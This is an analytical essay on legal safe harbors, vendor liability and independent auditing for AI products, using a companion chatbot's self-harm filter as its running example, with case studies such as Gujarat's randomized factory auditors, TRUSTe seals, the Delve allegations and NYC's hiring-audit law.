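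The protection is also limited to the attorney general's lawsuits under the act, so a family could still sue for negligence under ordinary law. And a company that carelessly missed a teenager's hint would probably not need the protection, because breaking the self-harm rule requires intent.

#### Colorado: no more safe harbor

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. It offered legal protection to companies that followed NIST's framework or a similar standard. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one that drops the duty of care and the impact assessments that companies needed for that protection, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

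Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool and keep records for three years. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable.

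A company could send every notice on time while its tool wrongly rejected thousands of qualified applicants. Those notices would give it little legal protection, because complying with the act is not a defense under any other law, including discrimination law. The earlier act, which Colorado repealed, required more work from companies but also gave them more legal protection for completing paperwork.

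Enforcement may be limited. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. EPIC, a privacy group, criticizes the law's many exemptions and points out that individuals can't sue under it.

Draft rules cover both this act and a separate Colorado law on chatbots. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months before the duties apply. From 2028, the attorney general must publicly report each year how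 many enforcement actions the office brought under the decision-making act and how many companies failed to fix violations in time.

#### California: a protocol, and a right to sue

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, applies directly to the companion company. The company must maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made.

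Like incident counts, the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety, because a company whose filter misses half of the users in danger will report about half as many referrals as it should.

The right to sue gives the company a stronger reason to care about outcomes. Someone injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. But they have to prove the violation as well as the injury. If the company has a protocol and runs a filter that catches one suicidal message in ten, a court will have to decide whether that satisfies the law. The danger Edelman described is that courts will accept what most companies do as compliance.

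AB 316, signed the same month, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that something else caused it. The law does not protect a company for owning a filter, though a jury could consider the filter as evidence of reasonable care.

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside assessment of AI. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An early version of SB 813 would have given developers with a certificate a defense against some injury lawsuits. Xinhua does not mention such a defense in its description of the signed law.

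A certificate could still become a defense in practice, as grievance procedures did before the Supreme Court created a formal one. Both laws define an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could approve all of these without measuring whether they reduce harm to teenagers.

#### Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI has also challenged Colorado's law in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the case could delay the law. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected in *A view from DC* (2026) that the law would start on 1 January, along with new Californian rules on automated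 decisions. Deployers therefore have to prepare for state laws that a court or Congress might later remove, which gives them a reason to prefer cheap compliance measures they can abandon.

The European Union has postponed its main AI duties, and the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These systems include tools for screening job applicants, but probably not ordinary companion chatbots. Companies that make high-risk systems will need risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. If they follow official EU standards, the law will presume that they comply.

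Under the revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. The directive applies to new products from 9 December 2026, including software that customers use online. A company can't avoid liability by showing that it bought a respected filter, although it can sometimes argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

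Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if it refuses. This makes hiding bad test results riskier, but it has less effect on a company that never ran the tests.

### Who pays when the filter fails

Software contracts usually prevent a deployer that has to pay for harm from recovering the money from its tool vendor. They limit the vendor's total liability, often to the fees for the past year, and exclude indirect losses. The limit in accessiBe's terms was a strict version of this clause.

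Suppose the companion company pays $50,000 a year for its filter, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The filter misses a series of suicidal messages, and a court orders the company to pay a family $2 million. The vendor would owe the company at most $50,000, or 2.5% of the award. The vendor might lose the customer, but it would have little legal reason to spend another million dollars improving the filter.

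The vendor can reasonably reply that it doesn't control the threshold, the chatbot or the staff who read the flags. If it had to cover every customer's losses, it would have to charge much more, and small deployers might go without a filter. A contract could hold the vendor responsible for what it does control by making it pay more only when the filter's recall on an agreed test falls below an agreed level.

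Laws limit such contracts in a few cases. Colorado's new act voids clauses that make one company cover the liability another incurs by discriminating through automated decisions. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. But the act doesn't otherwise restrict business contracts, so it wouldn't affect the cap on a self-harm filter.

A teenager never signed the vendor's contract, so the cap doesn't bind her, but under US law she might struggle to prove that a vendor she had never heard of owed her a duty of care. The EU directive makes her claim easier, because the maker of a defective component can be directly liable to the person the component injures. Neither the vendor nor the deployer can use a contract to avoid that liability. However, a small software vendor can get the deployer to agree not to recover from it any compensation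 the deployer has paid. Many makers of safety tools are start-ups, so deployers may see that clause often.

### How a shield can make the worse tool cheaper

Suppose the companion company expects to pay $2 million a year for harm to its users if it buys no tool. Tool A costs $50,000 and prevents 5% of the harm. Tool B costs $500,000 and prevents 60%. With A, the company would pay $50,000 for the tool and $1.9 million for the remaining harm, a total of $1.95 million. With B, it would pay $500,000 for the tool and $800,000 for the remaining harm, a total of $1.3 million, so it would buy B.

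Now suppose that owning either tool removes a share *s* of the remaining liability. The company's total costs become:

Tool A: $50,000 + $1,900,000 × (1 − s)

Tool B: $500,000 + $800,000 × (1 − s)

The two are equal when $1,100,000 × (1 − s) = $450,000, which makes *s* about 59%. Above that level, A is cheaper.

| Liability removed by owning a tool | Total cost with A | Total cost with B | The company buys |
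|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,950,000 | $1,300,000 | B |
| 30% | $1,380,000 | $1,060,000 | B |
| 59.1% | $827,000 | $827,000 | Either |
| 80% | $430,000 | $660,000 | A |
| 100% | $50,000 | $500,000 | A |

The liability shield changes who pays for the harm but not how much harm each tool prevents. When it removes 80% of liability, the company saves $230,000 by choosing tool A, but its users suffer an extra $1.1 million of harm.

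Limiting the shield to companies whose tools work would make B cheaper than A, but a fixed standard could discourage companies from choosing a better tool. If the law removed 80% of liability from companies whose tool prevents at least half of the harm, A would cost $1.95 million in total and B $660,000. Suppose tool C costs $900,000 and prevents 90% of the harm. Without a shield, C is the best choice, at a total of $1.1 million. With the shield, C's total is $940,000, so the company would choose B instead. Any shield above about 33% would have this effect. Arlen and Kraakman's rule is designed to avoid the problem, because a company that had monitored properly would still pay for the harm it caused.

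Weak enforcement changes the result again. Suppose the users suffer the same harm, but the company pays for only 40% of it, perhaps because most families never search the phone. The company would expect to pay $800,000 without a tool. Its total cost, including the tool, would be $810,000 with A and $820,000 with B, so it would buy nothing. If owning a tool removed 60% of its liability, the total would fall to $354,000 with A and $628,000 with B. The company would buy A, and its users would suffer 5% less harm. So reducing liability for mere ownership makes users less safe when companies would otherwise pay for most of the harm, but it can make them slightly safer when companies would otherwise pay for little of it.

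### Should the law offer a safe harbor at all?

Supporters of safe harbors have often wanted more protection than the Sentencing Guidelines give. Krawiec lists several of these supporters, though she disagrees with them. Charles Walsh and Alissa Pyrich argued in 1995 that compliance programs should protect companies from criminal liability. A 1996 *Harvard Law Review* note proposed letting companies with satisfactory programs apply for amnesty in advance. The Sentencing Commission argues more modestly that a lower fine gives companies a financial reason to police themselves and report what they find.

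AI companies' best argument for having the law list specific safety measures is probably predictability. A start-up with five employees can't know what a jury will consider reasonable care with suicidal users, but it can follow a list. Without a list, it might spend its money on lawyers or avoid useful features that carry some risk. For example, it might make its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness at all, which would be easy to defend in court but wouldn't help a lonely teenager.

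Opponents reply that companies soon aim to satisfy the list rather than prevent harm. Once a law names a framework, vendors can sell products that match it, and customers have less reason to ask what those products catch. Lists also go out of date, although Texas reduces this problem by referring to the latest version of NIST's profile. And if a shield takes $1.5 million off a company's liability, injured users and their families lose that much in compensation.

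A conditional safe harbor can answer part of this objection. Texas gives credit for finding a violation, and a better law would also require the company to fix the violation and show that the fix worked. The companion company, for example, would earn credit for discovering that its reviewers reached only 30% of its flags and then for reaching more. The credit should stay well short of full immunity so that the company still has a reason to do more than the minimum. The company would also need a trustworthy figure for how much harm its tool prevents, and the tool's vendor has an interest in that figure.

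## Can the checker be trusted when the checked firm pays?

An outside auditor could supply that figure. But the companion company would normally choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire it the next year, so the auditor would have an interest in the result too. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies have long worked under similar arrangements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on what happens when a firm can no longer choose its auditor.

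### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to get an annual environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

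Nobody involved trusted the results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that taking all the readings at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up numbers. The regulator hardly looked at the reports because it thought they were useless. The factories went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

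Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. Factories in one group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

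Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some factories that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Factory hires the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
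|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the bunching in the first row shows that some auditors were still adjusting their numbers. When the researchers measured emissions themselves about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. The reduction was modest, but few studies of auditing measure the harm itself.

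The new system didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and comparisons within the same firm still showed higher pollution readings at the assigned factories. So a deployer that picks an auditor with a good reputation may still get a flattering report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depended on one another. Without rechecks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business. An auditor paid too little can't afford to take the measurements. A law that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less.

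The results also depended on a regulator willing to act on honest audits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the factories at least once. It saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest ones cleaned up most. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

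Burnat and Davidson's model assumes a working audit, and the Gujarat experiment is the best evidence of how to get one. Rechecking should be easier for a self-harm filter than for a factory. Smoke varies from day to day, so an auditor can blame a false reading on chance, while a filter should give the same message nearly the same score each time unless someone has changed the filter. The rechecks should still be unannounced, because the companion company could lower its threshold just for an audit, as a factory can switch on its pollution controls.

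### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

Gujarat's factories had to have an audit, but many certificates are voluntary, and then it also matters who applies for one. In the 2000s, websites could pay a certifier for a privacy seal to display on their registration and checkout pages. The best-known certifiers were TRUSTe and BBBOnline. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined whether sites with these seals deserved more trust than sites without them. (He is not the Lauren Edelman who studied discrimination law.)

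Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* found that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, gave each registration form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed programs from the sites on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. A test address given to one certified site, which promised free gifts, received 485 emails a week.

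Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the seal was easy to get and bad sites especially wanted it. The seal itself probably didn't make these sites worse. A certificate is a good sign only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

The same thing could happen with AI companion apps. Suppose there are 80 safe apps and 20 unsafe ones, and 20 of the safe apps and 10 of the unsafe ones apply for a safety certificate. If the certifier approves everyone, 33% of the certified apps will be unsafe, compared with 14% of the uncertified ones. A parent who looked for the certificate would be choosing from the more dangerous group. If the certifier rejected 8 of the 10 unsafe applicants, only 9% of the certified apps would be unsafe, compared with 23% of the others, but the certifier would lose 8 of its 30 customers.

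TRUSTe seems to have lost very few customers by revoking their certifications. Edelman writes that it received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and did not require any member to change anything as a result. He also cites a report that it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. TRUSTe (2006) disputed his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. Both accounts could be true, since a bad website can improve and still be worse than average.

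Edelman's comparison has two other weaknesses. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't fully cover. His finding is therefore stronger evidence about what visitors should have concluded from the seal than about whether TRUSTe applied its own rules.

BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal was a mildly good sign. Edelman says that certifiers like it charge the companies they certify, so a certificate can be worth something even when the certified firm pays. But a certifier that raises its standards loses fees immediately, while any gain in reputation comes later, if at all. Worthless seals can also survive for years if some visitors are slow to learn that they mean nothing.

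### The accusations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies pass security audits, which puts it in the same part of the market as tools that assemble compliance evidence for AI products. The start-up quickly reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its main product helps companies get a SOC 2 report, which is an outside accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. Large customers often require this report before buying software.

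In March 2026 an anonymous customer, working with people at other customers, accused Delve of faking much of this process. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and used audit firms that approved them without proper checks. DeepDelver also alleged that the software supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place. The software could publish a web page listing a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work, and DeepDelver says the page for DeepDelver's own company listed a penetration test (a simulated attack) that never happened.

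The accusers relied partly on a leaked spreadsheet that led them to 494 SOC 2 reports. They said 493 of these contained an identical passage, according to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*, which treats the findings as unverified. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, they also claimed that all 259 reports of one type had identical auditor's conclusions, including the same typo, and that auditors' conclusions existed before clients had provided any evidence. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and repeats many of the allegations as fact.

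Delve denies wrongdoing. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, says an attacker bought the product under false pretenses, stole company data and used it in a smear campaign. He calls the posts a mix of invented claims, cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context, and says every compliance platform uses policy templates. Infinity Compliance quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report". Delve says independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports.

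The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Kaushik confirms that the spreadsheet was Delve's and that the product included templates for policies, risk assessments and board meetings. He says Delve grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company has offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacts with audit work. It promises to make clear that its templates are only starting points. The two sides still disagree about whether customers and auditors treated those templates as finished evidence, and whether Delve meant them to.

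Identical wording would not prove fraud, because auditors use standard language and companies on the same platform may have similar controls. A conclusion written before the auditor had seen any evidence would be much harder to defend. Delve's statement that it never signed a report doesn't rule that out, since one firm can draft a conclusion for another to sign. An investigator with the files could compare the dates of the drafts with the dates on which customers supplied their evidence.

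Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways". The removal shows that the accelerator no longer wanted the association, but not whether the allegations were true. WeMoral reports that a class action naming Delve was filed in a California federal court on 21 April. No government agency appears to have announced action against the company.

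The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) runs a program in which accountants review other firms' work. In May it told reviewers to look for SOC 2 audits with identical reports, risk assessments and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Such audits violate professional standards if they are identical because the auditor ignored each client's particular risks. The guidance doesn't mention Delve. Because looking at one audit file is often not enough, the AICPA suggests that reviewers who see signs of trouble compare about five.

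If the figure of 493 out of 494 is right, anyone comparing five of those reports would have found the same passage in at least four. But a customer deciding whether to trust a supplier normally sees only that supplier's report, which may look convincing on its own. A regulator that collected the audits of many companion apps could spot copied work that no parent or individual buyer would notice.

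The buyer could see the price, though. DeepDelver says that Delve's quote fell from $15,000 to $6,000 when DeepDelver's company threatened to go elsewhere, and that the lower price included a second security certification and 200 hours of penetration testing. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testing, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The factories in Gujarat were also buying audits for less than the work should have cost. DeepDelver's company signed anyway, and later adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. The company may have been a victim of the product, but it also wanted the report more than the security work.

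### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use AI or other automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote to get a bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. The audit must be independent, but employers arrange it themselves, so the auditors have some of the same incentives as the ones that Gujarat's factories hired.

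New York's state comptroller examined how well the city enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency found one problem among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the agency had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the agency's compliance reviews and handling of complaints.

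Those 17 findings are potential violations, and some of the employers may have had a good explanation. An employer that publishes no audit may be ignoring the law or may not use a tool the law covers, and its website may not show which. Rejected candidates can't help much either, because those who don't know that software ranked their applications have no reason to complain about it.

The colleges that rechecked the auditors in Gujarat and the comptroller who rechecked the regulator in New York both found far more violations than the original checkers had reported. The city agency had no obvious financial interest in finding so few, so a checker needs to search thoroughly as well as be independent of the firm it checks. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,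 so its record for 2026 may be better.

Better auditors also can't help if a firm is never audited. About 30% of the factories in the Gujarat experiment submitted no report in a given year, and assigning auditors did not clearly change that share. Some of those factories had closed or said the rules didn't cover them, but others risked the penalty.

### What model developers promise to let others check

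The companion company also depends on the model it rents, which its auditor may not be able to examine. Twelve leading developers have explained in published safety frameworks how they will manage catastrophic risks such as AI-enabled biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

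Independent oversight was "largely absent". Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, who, as employees, are a weaker check than outsiders. The median governance score was 20%, but a developer that adopted the best governance commitments its competitors had already made would have scored 75%. At least some of the missing oversight is therefore practical, because another AI company has already promised it. The scores cover written commitments, so a developer may do more or less than it has promised.

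An outside reviewer could check a developer's procedure (whether it ran the tests it promised) or its results (whether the safeguards work). Many frameworks are too vague for even a procedural review to establish much. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken commitments worded this way. All the developers studied scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

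The law may encourage this vagueness. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. A promise of outside testing "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to let an outside laboratory test every new model. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, though they don't attribute this to the fines.

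The frameworks deal with catastrophes, so none of this applies directly to suicidal teenagers. But a deployer that cites its developer's framework as evidence that its chatbot is safe would be relying on a document that was written for other risks and has had little outside checking.

### The cost of independence

Independent audits are expensive, and few people are qualified to audit AI. The assigned auditors in Gujarat earned 45,000 rupees, nearly twice what other factories said they paid, and the rechecks cost extra. If each recheck cost as much as the original reading, rechecking 20% of the readings would have added 9,000 rupees and brought the total to 2.25 times the usual price. Most of the increase in the fee went toward measurements that auditors should have been taking anyway. The cheaper audits cost less largely because auditors skipped work, and the results were of little use to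 the regulator.

The researchers raised the common fund themselves, so the factories didn't pay for their assigned audits. A permanent system could instead charge every company a fee and let a regulator hire the auditors. The checked firms would still pay, but none of them could reward or dismiss its own auditor. This arrangement would probably keep most of the benefit, although the experiment didn't test it. A flat fee could burden a five-person start-up, so the fee might have to depend on revenue or the number of users.

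The shortage of auditors is harder to judge. *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, in Accounting Today, reports that many accounting firms already offer services such as AI risk assessments and model testing, but that various difficulties will probably affect how quickly the work grows. The AICPA is also piloting an AI assurance certification with AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents, and expects to launch it fully in early 2027, the Journal of Accountancy reports. More trained auditors would help, but they will face the same pressure to please clients unless the way they are hired changes.

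In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, probably because it paid better. AI auditors may likewise seem scarce partly because too few customers are willing to pay for a thorough audit. But judging whether a chatbot's reply would help a suicidal teenager isn't a routine technical job like measuring smoke. An accounting firm would need clinicians for that, and it can't train them in a few months. Random assignment would also be difficult with only a handful of qualified firms, because some would already be advising the companies they had to audit.

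If auditors are scarce, it may be better to audit a few companies properly than to let every company buy a superficial report. Suppose there are 1,000 deployers and enough qualified auditors for 50 thorough audits a year. If a regulator chose companies at random, each would have a 5% chance of an audit. If a company saved $100,000 a year by neglecting its filter, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to make neglect unprofitable, even if an audit always caught it. Many start-ups couldn't pay that. But if only 100 of the deployers had many teenage users and the regulator used all 50 audits on that group, each company in it would have a 50% chance of an audit, and a penalty just above $200,000 would be enough.

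## What an auditor or regulator could check

Within an hour, the companion company could give an auditor its filter contract, its self-harm policy and a dashboard that counts millions of screened messages. All three could be genuine even if nobody at the company reads the messages the filter flags, so the auditor has to know what else to ask for. US prosecutors have a list of questions for companies under investigation, and several apply to a purchased filter.

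### The prosecutors' questions

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) starts with three questions: whether the program is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors use the answers to help decide whether to charge the company, what penalty to seek and what changes to demand.

Prosecutors may also ask dozens of narrower questions. If a company has outsourced part of its compliance work, they may ask who oversees the outside firm and how the company has assessed whether the arrangement works. They may ask whether the company has refused its compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds, which TD Bank would have found hard to answer. If the company uses data analytics, they may ask how it measures "accuracy, precision, or recall" (precision is the share of flags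 that are right). If it uses an AI system, they may ask how quickly it can detect and correct a bad decision, and what standard of human decision-making it compares the system with.

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche supplemented this guidance with a nine-page memo on AI, which federal agencies now call "Super Intelligence". The Department of Justice (2026) will apply the memo to companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports the memo's warning that a company can't prove its program works just by restricting what its AI may do and telling it to "follow the law". A guardrail that limits an agent's actions is one such restriction, so buying one doesn't alone prove that the company's program works.

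Prosecutors will also ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). This works against the compliance trap, because a company that chose to keep no records may have to explain why. A company that finds a problem in time to fix and report it can also cite that as evidence that its program worked.

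The memo creates no new legal duties, though, and prosecutors evaluate a program only when investigating a possible offense. Missing a teenager's hint about suicide usually isn't a federal crime. The companion company is more likely to hear these questions from a state attorney general or a family's lawyer, either of whom could easily take them from the memo.

### What counts as a good answer

The Justice Department says its questions about corporate compliance programs are neither a checklist nor a formula, and it doesn't define a satisfactory answer. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, reports that many companies treated an earlier version as a handbook and answered with whatever numbers they had. In one survey, half of the firms judged their training by how many employees completed it, which he compares to judging a teacher by how many students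 hand in the final exam. In another, 70% of firms tried to measure the impact of their compliance programs, but only half of those, or about a third of all firms, were reasonably confident that they were doing it properly.

Soltes would give a company credit only if it had at least one measure each for preventing misconduct, detecting it, and keeping its policies in line with the law. The company would also need rigorous evidence that each measure works. He would ignore how much the company spends, since it could spend more just to look compliant.

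He also warns about counts reported without the total. A firm that disciplined nine employees last year looks strict if it had nine violations, but not if it had fifty and punished only junior staff who brought in little revenue. Similarly, an auditor might think 54 flags a day is a lot if they don't know that 100 people were in danger.

Soltes would judge software that detects misconduct by what it newly finds, minus what people stop finding because they rely on it. Employees may stop reporting problems they expect the software to catch, and investigators may stop looking at anything it didn't flag. A filter with good recall could therefore leave users worse off if moderators stop reading the conversations they used to pick out themselves.

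Soltes thinks companies would struggle to game his approach because it consists of study designs rather than fixed targets. That seems optimistic for filters, since a company that learns which messages an auditor uses can tune its filter to them. The table applies his ideas and the prosecutors' questions to the companion company's filter.

| Prosecutors' question | What to find out | Paper evidence | Stronger evidence |
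|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Does the filter see the whole product? | The contract | The share of traffic covered, checked against bills |
| Resources and authority | Who controls the settings? | A written threshold policy | Every threshold change, with its reason and who approved it |
| Resources and authority | Do flags lead to help? | The number of flags | Time from flag to action, including flags nobody opened |
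| Resources and authority | Do findings change decisions? | Executives' statements | Launches delayed or changed because of a finding |
| Practice | Does the filter catch dangerous messages? | The vendor's recall figure | Hidden test cases sent through the live product |
| Practice | What does it miss? | A low number of complaints | A sample of unflagged conversations that people have reviewed |
| Practice | Does it reduce harm? | A certificate | Harm with the tool on and off |

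### Hidden test cases

An auditor can open accounts that look like ordinary teenagers' accounts, hold conversations that clinicians have written, and record what happens. Soltes tested hotlines in much the same way. Because the messages go through the live product, this method tests every step from coverage to response, while a vendor's benchmark tests only the classifier.

Hidden tests can also reveal whether people follow a policy they have signed. Soltes describes two investment banks that gave new analysts an exam and told them not to look anything up online. The banks found that more than twenty looked things up anyway, on company computers, even though failing would only have meant retaking the exam.

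Suppose the auditor sends 300 test cases and the filter catches them all. It might still miss some messages of this kind and have been lucky. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching 300 in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this upper limit. With 30 cases and no misses, the auditor could rule out only miss rates above about 10%.

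If the filter catches 80 out of 100, the best estimate of its recall is 80%, and the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.078

The true recall is therefore probably between about 72% and 88%. The table shows how the range narrows if the filter keeps catching 80% of a larger set.

| Test cases | Caught | Likely range for true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 80 | 72% to 88% |
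| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 1,280 | 78% to 82% |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many test cases. This matters if a contract makes the vendor pay more when recall falls below an agreed level. If the vendor promised 85%, catching 80 of 100 cases could be bad luck, but catching 320 of 400 would be good evidence that recall was below the promised level.

These ranges assume that the test cases are a random sample of the messages the filter should catch, but test cases usually aren't. A filter that catches 300 explicit statements about suicide may still miss most messages that only hint at it. Cases can also be too similar to each other. If the auditor wrote thirty versions of each of ten messages, the 300 passes may amount to only ten independent ones, too few to rule out a miss rate of 25%.

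The company could cheat by recognizing the auditor's accounts and applying a lower threshold to them. The accounts are easy to spot if they are all new, have never paid for anything and connect from the same office. Auditors can make this harder by keeping test accounts for months and using them for ordinary chat. They should also write new test cases for each audit. If the filter catches 95% of the test cases but only 60% of the dangerous messages that reviewers find in real conversations, the auditor should suspect that the company has tuned it to the test.

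Test cases also use up reviewers' time. Sending 300 over a week could add about 43 flags a day, so a real teenager might wait longer. The auditor can limit this by revealing that a case is a test as soon as a reviewer has decided what to do, before anyone calls an ambulance.

### Bills, settings and waiting times

The companion company can truthfully report that its filter covers every message if it doesn't count voice calls as messages. An auditor could instead compare the company's bills, which depend less on how it defines a message. The model developer charges for the replies its model generates, and the tool vendor may charge for each reply it checks. If the developer billed for 10 million replies last month and the vendor billed for checking 6 million, the filter covered at most 60% of the replies.

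The company could inflate the vendor's count by sending harmless traffic through the filter, but that would cost money and wouldn't help it pass hidden tests sent by voice or image. For a similar reason, the Department of Justice already tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's payments to a third party fit the work, whether the company has the right to audit that party's books, and whether it has ever used that right.

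The record of threshold changes shows who controls the filter. An auditor would want to know whether a product manager raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 during the week that reviewers fell behind, and whether anybody estimated how many more people the filter would miss. A record with no changes can also be a bad sign. If the vendor has upgraded its classifier twice and the company has never adjusted the threshold, probably nobody has checked the setting.

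A company could leave changes out of the record. The auditor can check for this by sending the same few messages on random days throughout the year. If the filter flags a message in March but not in June, either the threshold changed or the vendor upgraded the classifier, and the vendor should have its own record of upgrades.

An auditor checking response times should ask for the slowest cases and the number of flags that nobody ever opened, as well as the average. Suppose an automatic reply closes 90 of 100 flags within a minute, while the other ten wait two days for a person. The median time is at most a minute and the average is almost five hours, but the auditor couldn't tell from either figure that one flag in ten waited two days.

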